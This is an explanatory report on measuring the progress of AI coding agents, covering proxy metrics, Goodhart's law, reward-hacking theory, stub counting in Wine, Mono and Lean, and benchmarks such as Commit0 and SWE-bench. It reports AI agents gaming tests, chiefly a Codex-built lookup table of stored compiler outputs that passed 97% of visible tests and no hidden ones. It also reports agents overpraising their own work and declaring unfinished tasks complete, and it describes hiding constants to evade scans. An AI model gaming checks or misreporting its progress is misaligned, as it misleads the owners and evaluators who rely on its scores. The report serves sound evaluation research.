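# Progress metrics for software built by AI agents: what to count, how counts are gamed, and how to correct them

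## What a progress metric is and how an agent can game it

A progress metric is a number meant to show how much of a program an AI agent has finished. Common metrics count the lines of code written, the functions that exist, the files translated from an older version, and the tests that pass. The project's owner wants a program that works, but no single number measures that directly, so evaluators use proxy metrics that are easy to compute and stand in for working software. An agent games a proxy metric when it raises the number without a matching improvement in how well the software works, whether or not it intends to. Many papers call this reward hacking.

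A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The model on its own answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness lets it work for hours. It passes the task to the model, which replies with a request, such as opening a file or running the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next prompt, and calls the model again. On a long task the prompt can outgrow what the model handles well, so Anthropic has built harnesses that wipe it and start a fresh agent from a written handoff note.

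Agent developers and programmers use the word "scaffold" differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and notes that usage varies. The programmers' sense is older. Anderson (2000), in university lecture notes, lists stubs and test data as the scaffolding of a system under construction. In this report, "harness" means the software that runs the agent, and "scaffolding" means code in the product that supports or reserves a place for functionality without supplying it, such as declarations, generated bindings, configuration and stubs. A stub is a named function with no working body.

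### Why evaluators count instead of reading

Having a competent person read a program might be the most reliable way to check it, but agents write too much code for that. One of the 30 programming tasks for agents in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about nine working weeks to read it, and the agent could have rewritten it several times by then. Zhao and colleagues argue that when there is too much code to review, oversight reduces to the automated test suite.

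Smaller pieces of work often go unread too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (May 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that agents had submitted to popular repositories, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Most of the rest had reviews only from other agents. By the study's counts, people helped review about one pull request in six, though the true share is probably higher because maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment. When people do review AI-generated code, the work takes somewhat longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

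Asking the agent how far it has got is even easier, but it is a worse measure of progress. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre.

The remaining option is to count, which requires a matching rule, the criterion an item must meet to count as implemented. Suppose an agent has to rewrite an image-processing library with 400 public functions. After a week, all 400 names exist in the new version, 250 of them have a body, and 180 behave as the documentation specifies. Interface coverage, the share of public functions and options that the new version is said to provide, is 100%, 62.5% or 45%, depending on the matching rule. Evaluators who want the strictest figure usually run tests. The agent can run visible tests while it works, but it never sees hidden tests, which evaluators use only for scoring.

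### One number with three uses

Evaluators report a progress metric to show a manager or the public how far a project has come, feed it back to the agent to help it decide what to do next, and use it to rank agents or versions of the same program. Using the same number for all three purposes is convenient, but it causes much of the trouble with gaming.

If a pass rate appears only in a monthly report, nobody writes code to raise it, so the faults that the tests miss cause only ordinary measurement error. Once the harness shows the agent the pass rate after every change, the agent keeps any change that raises it, including changes that exploit gaps in the tests. If evaluators then keep the highest-scoring version, they favour versions whose scores most overstate their quality. Nobody can detect the problem from the report, because it contains the same inflated pass rate.

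Zhao and colleagues observed this when they asked for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside a search program called AIDE, which generates many versions and builds on the one with the best visible score. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later version, the agent ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version looked up each input and returned the stored answer. AIDE selected it over the real compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests. It passed none of the hidden tests, and without them the reported score would have been 97%.

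Training can add the same kind of pressure before a project begins. Hugging Face lists passed and failed tests among the rewards that developers use to update a model's weights. Long tasks also give agents more time to inspect the files and the checking machinery for shortcuts, as *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of work lasting many hours, notes. It found that attempted exploits used well under half the tokens (units of text) of honest runs at the same task. None of those attempts earned any reward, so the saving was only potential, but it shows an incentive to cheat.

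### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is older than software agents. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the more familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

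*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the failures that Goodhart's law covers. It describes them using a goal G that a regulator cares about and a metric M that the regulator can observe. In software, the regulator is the evaluator. The software examples below do not come from the paper.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. The model is M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise. Suppose an evaluator generates fifty versions of a program and keeps the one with the best pass rate. True quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, luck in which bugs the tests hit adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, only 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of a version's measured lead is then real, so a version that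 scores 20 points above the mean is probably about 16 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant say that every inexact metric is subject to this effect. It is the mildest of the four types because an evaluator who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric outside the range in which anyone has observed its relation to the goal. In the simplest version, the goal G equals the metric M + x up to some threshold value of M, and M + y beyond it. Suppose that among ordinary modules, which have between ten and two hundred tests each, those with more tests have fewer bugs. An evaluator who uses this rule to choose an agent-written module with 20,000 tests has left that range, and most of those tests may repeat one another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards this variant as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes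 sharply and often without warning.

In causal Goodhart, the evaluator's intervention breaks the correlation between the metric and the goal. For example, test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, may correlate with reliability because careful programmers produce both. If the evaluator orders the agent to raise coverage to 95%, the agent can do so without programming more carefully, so reliability may not improve.

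Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The evaluator rewards the agent for M, so the agent's effective goal becomes its original goal plus M. The agent then finds a way to raise M that the evaluator had not considered. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The table of stored compiler outputs is an example of adversarial Goodhart.

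The variants often occur together, and not everyone accepts the division. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair, but the scheme is still useful to evaluators because the variants need different remedies. A statistical correction deals with noise, for example, but not with a lookup table. Manheim and Garrabrant add that how much all these effects matter depends on how heavily the proxy is optimized, so an agent that can try hundreds of versions overnight makes an old problem worse.

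El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. Over-optimizing can be either useless for the goal or actively harmful to it, and harm is more likely when the tail is long.

### Whether a proxy can be safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy leaves no room for gaming at all. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

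J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A switch from π to π′ then improves the score and worsens the result. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning these rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the proxy counts clean rooms. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, but the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together only 2.5, so the proxy is hackable. If the kitchen were worth 2, it would not be. A count of implemented functions has the same weakness whenever one function matters more than two others combined, which must be true of nearly every real library.

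The main theorem applies to any set of policies with "volume", meaning that the set contains some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities. The set of all policies that may act at random is one example. In such a set, leaving aside rewards that are the same for every policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a fixed direction of improvement. If two reward functions have even slightly different directions and the policy can be adjusted freely, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets have volume.

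For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Such a proxy can, for example, give two policies equal scores where the true reward ranks one above the other, but it never reverses the true reward's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added the small missing condition that the policies' action frequencies, taken as points in space, must not all lie on one line.

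The two theorems can be compared to two uses of a progress metric. Ranking ten finished agents resembles the finite case, in which a safe proxy exists, though a given test suite may not be one. Training an agent on the score shifts its probabilities by small amounts in many directions, which is closer to the case in which no merely approximate proxy is safe. The comparison is loose because the proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and optimizing it counts as hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than the base policy already achieved.

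### Stored answers and code that merely fits the tests

These definitions don't depend on what the agent was trying to do, but how a score came to exceed the quality of the software still matters to evaluators. Another task from Zhao and colleagues offers a useful comparison with the compiler. They asked agents for a SQL database, a program that answers structured queries about tables of data. The agents often wrote separate handlers for selecting rows, joining tables, grouping and filtering groups. In one such program, each handler passed its own visible tests, for a visible score of 100%. But the handlers shared no record of which columns existed, so queries that combined these operations failed, and the hidden score was 35%.

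The database contains real work, and Zhao and colleagues describe this pattern as not deliberate. They found it far more often than outright exploits. The lookup table, however, has no purpose except to pass the tests. This suggests a practical definition: gaming is deliberate when the code contains a mechanism that could only serve to raise the score. Applying it doesn't require guessing the model's intentions.

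*Countdown-Code* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its monitor flags a solution that copies specific values from the visible tests, or that returns fixed answers that pass those tests and would not generalize. Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough to count as reward hacking, since the solution may just have a bug. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Both kinds of solution mislead anyone who relies on the visible score, so both are gaming in the broad sense, and the hidden tests reveal both. Telling them apart requires looking at the code or the record of how the agent produced it.

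### The two errors of a verifier

A verifier is whatever decides whether submitted work counts as correct, such as a test suite, a comparison with a reference program or a human reviewer. False acceptance means counting wrong or empty work as done, as happened when the lookup table scored 97% on the visible tests. False rejection means failing to count correct work. Together these errors determine how far a reported pass rate is from the true one.

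False rejection gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like a failure of the agent. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that found this problem. When a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. Anthropic advises evaluators to write a reference solution that passes every check, and to suspect the task before the agent when a strong model fails all of many attempts.

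A second case from Anthropic is harder to judge. In a simulated flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better outcome, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic presents this as good work that the evaluation missed, though an airline might agree with the grader.

Evaluators can usually reduce one error, accepting unfinished work or rejecting finished work, only by risking more of the other. In the image library, a verifier that looks for function names will reject almost no finished functions but will accept every stub. A verifier that requires output byte-for-byte identical to the old library's will catch nearly all the stubs, but it will also reject a correct function that writes the same image with a different timestamp in the file.

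## Counting implementations and setting scaffolding apart: from lines of code to stub counts

Software projects had to measure unfinished work long before agents wrote code. Managers counted how much code existed or how much the program was supposed to do, and testers measured how much of the code their tests reached. Evaluators of coding agents still use these measures, but the flaws in these measures matter more when an agent writes the code.

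### Size, coverage and planted faults

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, but definitions differ. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) uses LOC for a count that includes blank lines and comments, and SLOC for executable lines only. Longer code scores higher on both. Merging three copies of a routine into one improves the program but lowers the count. An agent can also raise the line count by generating thousands of lines of declarations without adding anything that runs.

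Line counts are also hard to compare across languages. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build parsers, decoders and similar programs in MoonBit from published standards. MoonBit is a young language that they say often needs less code for the same specification. They exclude tests from their line counts and treat the result only as a "coarse proxy for system scale", which seems about right.

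Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed function points in 1979 as a measure of software size that doesn't depend on the programming language. An analyst reads the requirements and counts the program's inputs, outputs and queries, the files it maintains and the files it reads from other systems. Complex items get more points, with a simple input worth 3 and a complex internal file worth 15 in the standard version. The total helps with estimating costs, but it doesn't measure how hard each function is to implement. An image filter has one input and one output whether it inverts the colours or removes motion blur. The total also doesn't show whether the work is finished. Because the points come from the requirements, an input form that discards whatever the user types gets as many points as one that saves it.

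Statement coverage, the simplest form of test coverage, counts the executable statements that tests run. It reveals code that no test runs, but a test can run a line without checking what the line did, so a suite that calls every function and ignores the results can reach 100%. Stricter versions include decision coverage, which is the fraction of branches that the tests take, and modified condition coverage, which requires 2ⁿ test cases for a decision made up of n yes-or-no conditions, or 32 for five conditions.

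Mutation testing instead measures whether the tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted call, and runs the tests on each copy. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it. The score is the share of mutants killed, excluding equivalent mutants, whose changes don't affect the output. Suppose a loop counts up from zero in ones and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" produces an equivalent mutant, which no test can kill.

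No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and checking by hand is slow, so Inozemtseva and Holmes used the common shortcut of assuming that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent. They acknowledge that this overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, the shortcut removed 9,630 of 27,565 mutants, or 35%. The full suite then kills all the remaining mutants by construction, however many gaps it has. The scores can still be used to compare smaller suites, but they don't measure absolute quality.

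Inozemtseva and Holmes designed their study, the main one on whether coverage predicts how well tests find faults, to make that comparison. Larger suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, so the two can rise together even if coverage itself contributes little, and several earlier studies had not controlled for suite size. They took five Java systems of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines and, from each system's tests, drew 1,000 random subsets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), for 31,000 suites in all. They then measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants it killed.

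It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) quotes Inozemtseva and Holmes's finding that coverage had a moderate to high correlation with test suite effectiveness when they ignored suite size. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. The number of tests had a moderate to very high correlation with effectiveness. Stricter kinds of coverage gave no more insight than statement coverage. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a quality target.

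At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which seems at first to contradict this. They compared projects with one another, using roughly 200 suites that developers had written, and found that statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than branch or path coverage did. Their argument is that working programmers rarely choose between suites for one program; they have a single suite and want to know whether it is any good. Adding suite size to their model did not improve it, though Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that coverage may already have carried the information about size. (Gopinath and Holmes later returned to the problem together in Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), which proposes a way to judge how well a set of test goals represents a given fault.)

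Both findings can be true, since coverage may distinguish well-tested projects from badly tested ones even though a rise in coverage within one project is weak evidence that its tests have improved. An evaluator who tells an agent to raise coverage is relying on that weaker evidence.

Neither coverage nor mutation testing can detect a function that nobody wrote, because it has no lines to run or alter. If an agent leaves out the hardest half of a library, both scores may rise. Measuring completeness requires a list of what the program should contain, and the best precedents come from projects that re-create someone else's software.

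### How Wine and Mono counted their stubs

Wine is a free re-creation of the Windows system libraries that lets Windows programs run on Linux and similar systems. A Windows program refers to library functions by name, so Wine's developers often need a name before they have written the function behind it. In that case, they can declare the function a stub in the library's list of entries. According to the manual for Wine's build tool, a stub makes the name available for linking, but calling it ends the program with an error message.

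Another tool writes the stubs automatically. In an example from Wine (2002), one command creates stubs for all 22 functions in a compression library. The resulting library has 100% interface coverage by name, but none of the functions work. The stubs are still useful because a developer porting an application can link the application and fill in the functions it needs.

Progress figures calculated from these lists can be inaccurate. In *About Win API Stats*, Alex (2009) found 40 entries marked as stubs and 194 ordinary ones in the list for crypt32, a cryptography library, and concluded that the library was about 83% implemented. Forum user Thunderbird (2009) replied that an ordinary entry may still lead to a stub, since developers had stubbed many functions in the C code. The count also missed functions that programs reach through COM, a Windows system in which an object supplies a table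 of function addresses instead of exported names. Thunderbird thought that only people who knew a library well could estimate how complete it was.

Wine's own statistics page used a better rule. Julliard (2007), in *winapi_stats*, gave each library separate columns for "real stubs", "pseudo stubs" and "forwards", and calculated

% implemented = (total functions − real stubs − pseudo stubs) / total functions × 100.

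A real stub is an entry that the list declares as one. The counting program, which survives as Debian's *winapi_extract*, counts a function as a pseudo stub if its C code contains "FIXME" followed by "stub" before the next semicolon. This works when developers log such a message, but a function that returns "success" without logging anything counts as implemented. Deleting the word "stub" from a message would also raise the percentage.

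Forwards caused a different error. A forwarded function is implemented in another library, and the formula counts it as implemented without checking whether it ends at a stub. The counting program prints the number of forwards that end in stubs on a second line, but Julliard's script reads only the first. For a library of 100 functions with 25 stubs and 25 forwards, 5 of which lead to stubs elsewhere, the page would show 75% implemented instead of 70%. In an extreme case, Wine's *psapi.dll* (2012) had 25 forwards and no functions of its own, and was listed as 100% implemented. That may fairly describe what a program can call, but adding up libraries this way counts one implementation several times.

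Even the list of libraries needed correcting. Some libraries exist only in Wine, for example to connect it to Linux sound systems, and have no Windows counterpart. Gouget (2004), in *To Do A.11*, wanted to leave them out of the statistics because they had no stubs. A week later the statistics page showed 19,640 functions and a total of 100%, which everyone in the discussion knew was wrong. Gouget (2004), in *winapi_stats*, found that several Wine-only libraries were still in the table and that some stub counts didn't match the source files.

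Wine's developers eventually removed the page. Taylor (2009), in *Wine Project Status Outdated by Almost 2 Years*, had complained about stale status figures, and the discussion under his report went on for years. Kyle Auble argued in 2012 that up-to-date statistics could show new contributors where to help. Nikolay Sivov said in reply to a later enquiry that the page counted exported names and did not show whether they were fully implemented, and Matteo Bruni called it "actually misleading if anything". When a user called bkensche reported the page missing, Julliard, who had written the script, replied that it "was not providing useful information". The matching rule was too weak for the question people used it to answer, though nobody had gamed the page.

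Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET platform, tracked missing code separately from unfinished code. In *Missing Types from corlib* (2002), Mono's founder, de Icaza, suggested that a program should compare Mono's libraries with Microsoft's and list the missing classes. He also mentioned plans for a MonoTODO tag that developers could attach to unfinished code. Mono's *Generating class status pages* (2007) describes the tools that followed. One program extracts the public classes and methods from a compiled library into a file, and another compares two such files. Mono's *class status* explains that, for its public status pages, Mono compared each new build with a fixed description of an official .NET release. The comparison checks declarations, so a method with the right name and parameters counts as a match regardless of what its code does.

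A separate tool, MoMA, examined an application and reported which of its calls might fail on Mono. Mono's *issue descriptions* list four kinds:

- Missing methods don't exist in Mono even as stubs, and a program that calls one crashes.
- Methods tagged MonoTODO may lack a small detail or may do nothing at all.
- Some methods raise NotImplementedException, an error that .NET code uses for missing functionality.
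- Calls to native libraries, written outside .NET, may work on one operating system and not on another.

Mono's developers admitted that the third category (methods that raise NotImplementedException) was unreliable, because some of these methods raise the exception only in rare circumstances and otherwise work. Microsoft's original .NET code has such methods too. *1309 instantiations of NotImplementedException*, Microsoft's index of the places where the .NET source code creates the exception, lists many methods in basic system classes. A rule that treats the exception as proof of a stub would therefore count working methods as stubs even in a faithful copy of Microsoft's code.

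### A method for counting implementations

The list of items has to exist before the agent starts work, and the evaluator should take it from something the agent can't edit, such as the original's public interface, its documentation or a published standard. Otherwise the agent can raise its percentage by shortening the list. If 80 of 200 functions work, dropping 40 unfinished ones raises the score from 40% to 50%. Wine's experience suggests that the evaluator should also remove items that exist only in the new version and look for functions that a scan of exported names misses.

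The evaluator then chooses a unit to count. Files are easy to count, and some 2026 reports on agent-built programs give file counts, but a translated file can contain any number of empty functions. Function counts are more informative, though functions vary greatly in size. Specified behaviours, such as "returns an error for a truncated file", are closest to what the owner wants, but someone has to write them all down.

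Counting classes rather than members can greatly change a comparison. Portable.NET, another re-creation of Microsoft's platform, published both counts. Its page for the basic *System Namespace* listed 7 incomplete classes with 14 missing members (methods, properties and other parts). Its page for the *System.Windows.Forms Namespace*, which handles windows and buttons, listed 109 incomplete classes with 2,319 missing members. The second namespace had about 16 times as much left to do by class count and about 166 times as much by member count.

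Next, the evaluator applies matching rules in order of strictness and records how many items fail each rule. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to rewrite an image library with 200 public functions, and the owner wants to stop using the original.

| Matching rule | Functions that fail here | Functions left | Share of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The name exists | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| The signature (parameters and result type) matches | 0 | 180 | 90% |
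| The body does more than raise "not implemented" | 30 | 150 | 75% |
| The body does more than return a constant | 20 | 130 | 65% |
| The function doesn't forward to the original library | 10 | 120 | 60% |
| The function passes all its behaviour tests | 40 | 80 | 40% |

The rule against constants can reject correct functions. Suppose the specification calls for a constant in 6 of the 20 constant functions. One returns the name of the file format, for example, and another reports that the format doesn't support animation. The right count at that point is 136 functions, or 68%, and if the 6 pass their tests, the final count is 86, or 43%. An evaluator can avoid most of these false rejections by checking whether the original function also returns a constant. If it does, the rule shouldn't apply, and the same goes for the exceptions in Microsoft's source code.

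Function bodies need inspecting even when behaviour tests are available, mainly because of forwarding. The 10 functions that call the original library behave exactly as it does, so they pass every behaviour test. If the other 14 constants and all the stubs fail, tests alone would give 80 + 10 + 6 = 96 functions, or 48%, and the owner wouldn't discover that 10 of those depend on the old library until uninstalling it. The simplest remedy is to run the tests on a machine without the old library. Forwarding is not always a fault, however. Wine's forwards lead to other parts of Wine, and if the owner had asked only for a more convenient way to call the old library, those 10 functions would be finished.

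The simpler rules also help where tests cover few cases. A function that returns "no error" for every file will pass a test suite that contains only valid files, but a reader or a simple scan can easily identify it. An agent can evade these scans by hiding a constant behind a few lines of pointless arithmetic, so the evaluator should treat a non-trivial body as necessary but not sufficient for an implementation.

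Scaffolding belongs on its own line in the report. For the image library, the full count is 80 functions that pass all their tests, 40 with substantial bodies that fail at least one, 10 forwards, 20 constants (6 of them correct), 30 stubs and 20 missing. These categories add up to 200, so readers who prefer a different rule can calculate their own percentage.

The last step is to subtract what the starter project already scores. Agents often begin with some code in place, and an evaluator who measures only the end result credits them with it. The remedy is to run the whole procedure on the untouched starter project first. If N is the number of items, B the number that pass at the start and S the number that pass at the end, the agent's share of the available work is

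(S − B) / (N − B).

Suppose the image library's starter project contained all 180 names and 8 working functions. The agent made no progress if we count names, since it started and finished with 180. It completed 72 of the 192 missing or broken functions, or 37.5%, if we count by behaviour. Comparing function by function is better than subtracting two totals, because an agent that finishes 12 functions and breaks 4 working ones has the same total as one that finishes 8 and breaks none.

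### What scaffolding is worth and how weights change the total

Scaffolding is still useful, even though the main count excludes it. Stubs let the rest of a program compile and link, so people or other agents can start on the parts that depend on them. Declarations can also settle the interface early. In SWE-AGI, a MoonBit keyword lets the evaluators fix each function's signature before any code exists, and the compiler rejects a program that doesn't match it.

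A stub can be better than an attempt at the real function. In *Commit0*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that fill in the missing code of Python libraries one file at a time. Their agent passed 22% of the tests when it completed the files in a random order, but 17% when it started with the files that others depend on, which they had expected to help. On inspection, they found that later files built on earlier ones that the agent had got wrong, and that wrong code did more harm than empty code.

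Evaluators have good reason to prefer stubs that raise an error. A Wine stub stops the program with an error, so nobody can mistake it for a working function. An empty Python function just returns None, and the fault may surface much later in an unrelated place. But a metric that penalizes "not implemented" errors and ignores functions that return constants encourages the agent to write stubs that fail silently. In the image library, making the 30 stubs return constants would raise the count under the third rule from 75% back to 90%, while making the library more dangerous to use.

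All the percentages so far treat every function as equally important. One alternative is to weight each function by how often real programs call it. Suppose 20 of the 200 functions account for 60% of calls from real programs, and the other 180 share the remaining 40%. If the 80 working functions include all 20 of the most used, the weighted score is 60 + (60/180) × 40, or about 73%. If the 80 include none of those 20, it is (80/180) × 40, or about 18%. The unweighted score is 40% in both cases.

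Mono's developers had data of this kind. *Top 1619* (de Icaza, 2006) combined 244 user reports from MoMA and found 1,619 calls to functions that Mono lacked or had tagged as unfinished. Such a list is a better guide to what to write next than a list of every missing method, although the people who ran the tool and sent in reports may not be typical. Anyone who can adjust the weights after seeing the results can game the metric, so evaluators should fix the weights in advance, along with the list.

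An average can contain weights that nobody chose. For the 16 smaller libraries in Commit0, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues list how many tests their best agent passed in each. Averaging the 16 pass rates gives 26%, the figure in the paper's introduction (its results table has 29.3%). Pooling the tests gives 1,138 out of 10,398, or 11%. Most of the difference comes from babel, a library for translating software into other languages, where the agent passed no tests. Babel has more than half of all the tests, so it makes up more than half of the pooled score but only one sixteenth of the average.

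### Benchmarks that start from stubs or from nothing

Commit0 consists of 54 Python libraries, and its starter projects are almost entirely scaffolding. To prepare one, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues parse the original source code, replace the body of every public function with `pass` (Python's instruction to do nothing), and delete all private functions. They treat a function as public if it has a docstring, a description at the top of the function. The agent gets the documentation, the emptied code and the tests, which it can run any number of times. The score is the share of tests that pass.

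Counting names would be useless here, since the untouched project already has every public function. Counting the remaining `pass` statements would also be unreliable. In portalocker, a library that stops two programs from writing to a file at once, the preparation entirely removed the functions that lock and unlock files. It left a single `pass` in the file, in a class that legitimately needs no body. The researchers had told an agent to fill in `pass` statements, and it found nothing to do and stopped. Every test then failed because the library had no `lock` function. A stub counter would have reported a stub where nothing was missing and overlooked the functions that were.

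Tests avoid this problem, but they need the baseline. An empty Python function returns None, so a test that expects None, such as one for a search that finds nothing, may pass before the agent has written any code. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues don't report what the untouched projects score. This probably makes little difference for most libraries, but their agent passed only 3 of 376 tests for chardet, which guesses a text's character encoding. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether those 3 tests passed because of the agent's code.

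The strongest harness that Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tried, OpenHands, passed only 43% of the tests on the 16 smaller libraries and 15% on all 54. Those results are from 2024, and later models are much stronger. They also required each library to have tests that cover over 90% of its code. This excludes libraries with large untested areas, but given what Inozemtseva and Holmes found, it can't guarantee that the tests catch most faults.

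SWE-AGI also supplies declarations, but it shows the agent only 10% of the tests and counts a task as solved only if the program passes every hidden one. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 19 of 22 tasks. Counting solved tasks can give a much lower score than counting passed tests. On the six easiest tasks, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-source model, passed 92% of all tests but solved only two of the tasks.

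*RPG* (2025) argues that detailed skeletons limit an agent's freedom to plan, and introduces a benchmark in which agents re-create six well-known Python projects from high-level descriptions. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) also gives agents less structure than Commit0, providing only a single requirements document and an empty workspace. The agent must decide how to organize the code, write it and package it as an installable library. The benchmark then runs the original project's tests, which the agent never sees.

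Preparing the 104 tasks required fixing the list of classes and functions in advance. A program first scans each original library and extracts the name, signature and location of every class and function. Annotators describe what each one does, and a second scan checks that the document omits none of them. An omission would make some tests impossible to pass, a kind of false rejection that still occurs in stricter benchmarks. The baseline is simple because the workspace starts empty, so tests that import the library fail. However, the agent still receives much of the scaffolding as text, because the requirements document, which averages about 18,800 tokens, includes signatures and the expected directory structure.

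The highest average test pass rate in *NL2Repo-Bench* was 40.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, but it passed every test for only 3 of the 104 libraries. The older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37.0% but fully passed 5, so the ranking depends on whether one counts tests or finished libraries. An owner who needs a working library would probably care more about the number of finished libraries, although a difference of one or two could easily be luck. The agents' own judgment of when they had finished was unreliable. Qwen3-Thinking ended 49% of its tasks within 100 turns by declaring them complete, but its average pass rate was 13.8%.

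Those models were from 2025, but finished libraries remained rare in at least one later study. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) used the same benchmark to compare several ways of organizing a team of agents, and none of the 520 attempts with each method passed a library's full test suite. Counting only finished libraries would make all the methods look identical, which is a practical reason to report a partial score as well.

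### Lean's "sorry"

Mathematicians who write computer-checked proofs have a placeholder that is much easier to count. In Lean, a programming language for such proofs, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean provisionally accepts the statement, prints a warning, and records the gap as an axiom (an assumption without proof) named `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a given theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. If the main result depends on a lemma that still contains a `sorry`, `sorryAx` appears in its list.

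Ordinary software has no such record. A Python function that calls a stub has a normal body and satisfies every rule in the table above except the behaviour tests. Some of the 40 failing functions in the image library could be complete and fail only because they call one of the 30 stubs. Someone would have to trace the calls to find out.

An agent working in Lean could avoid `sorry` by declaring its own axiom, but that axiom appears in the same list, and a checker can reject anything beyond the three standard axioms that most Lean mathematics relies on. Lean can't check whether the theorem matches what the mathematician meant. An agent that can edit the definitions may be able to make a hard statement trivially true and then prove it without any placeholder. The evaluator therefore has to lock the definitions and the statement before work starts, and a person still has to read them.

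## Passing tests as the measure, 2023 to early 2026

Behaviour tests gave the strictest count in the image-library example, but someone has to write them. Open-source projects already have many, because programmers who fix a bug usually add a test to show that it is gone. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago turned more than two thousand of these fixes into a benchmark called SWE-bench, which became one of the most widely used measures of coding agents.

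### How SWE-bench scores a patch

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed test files. They split each of these into two patches, which are files that list the lines to add and remove. The test patch holds the changes to the tests, and the gold patch holds the rest, which is the human programmer's fix.

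To find out which tests matter for a task, the researchers ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch, which is the human fix. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the patch and passed afterwards, so they show whether a model's patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they show whether it breaks something that worked. The researchers dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped those whose tests called functions introduced by the fix, because a model could hardly guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its gold patch changes about 15 lines in a codebase of about 400,000.

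The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch. The scoring program restores the old code, installs it, adds the project's new tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The model resolves the task only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The score is the share of tasks resolved.

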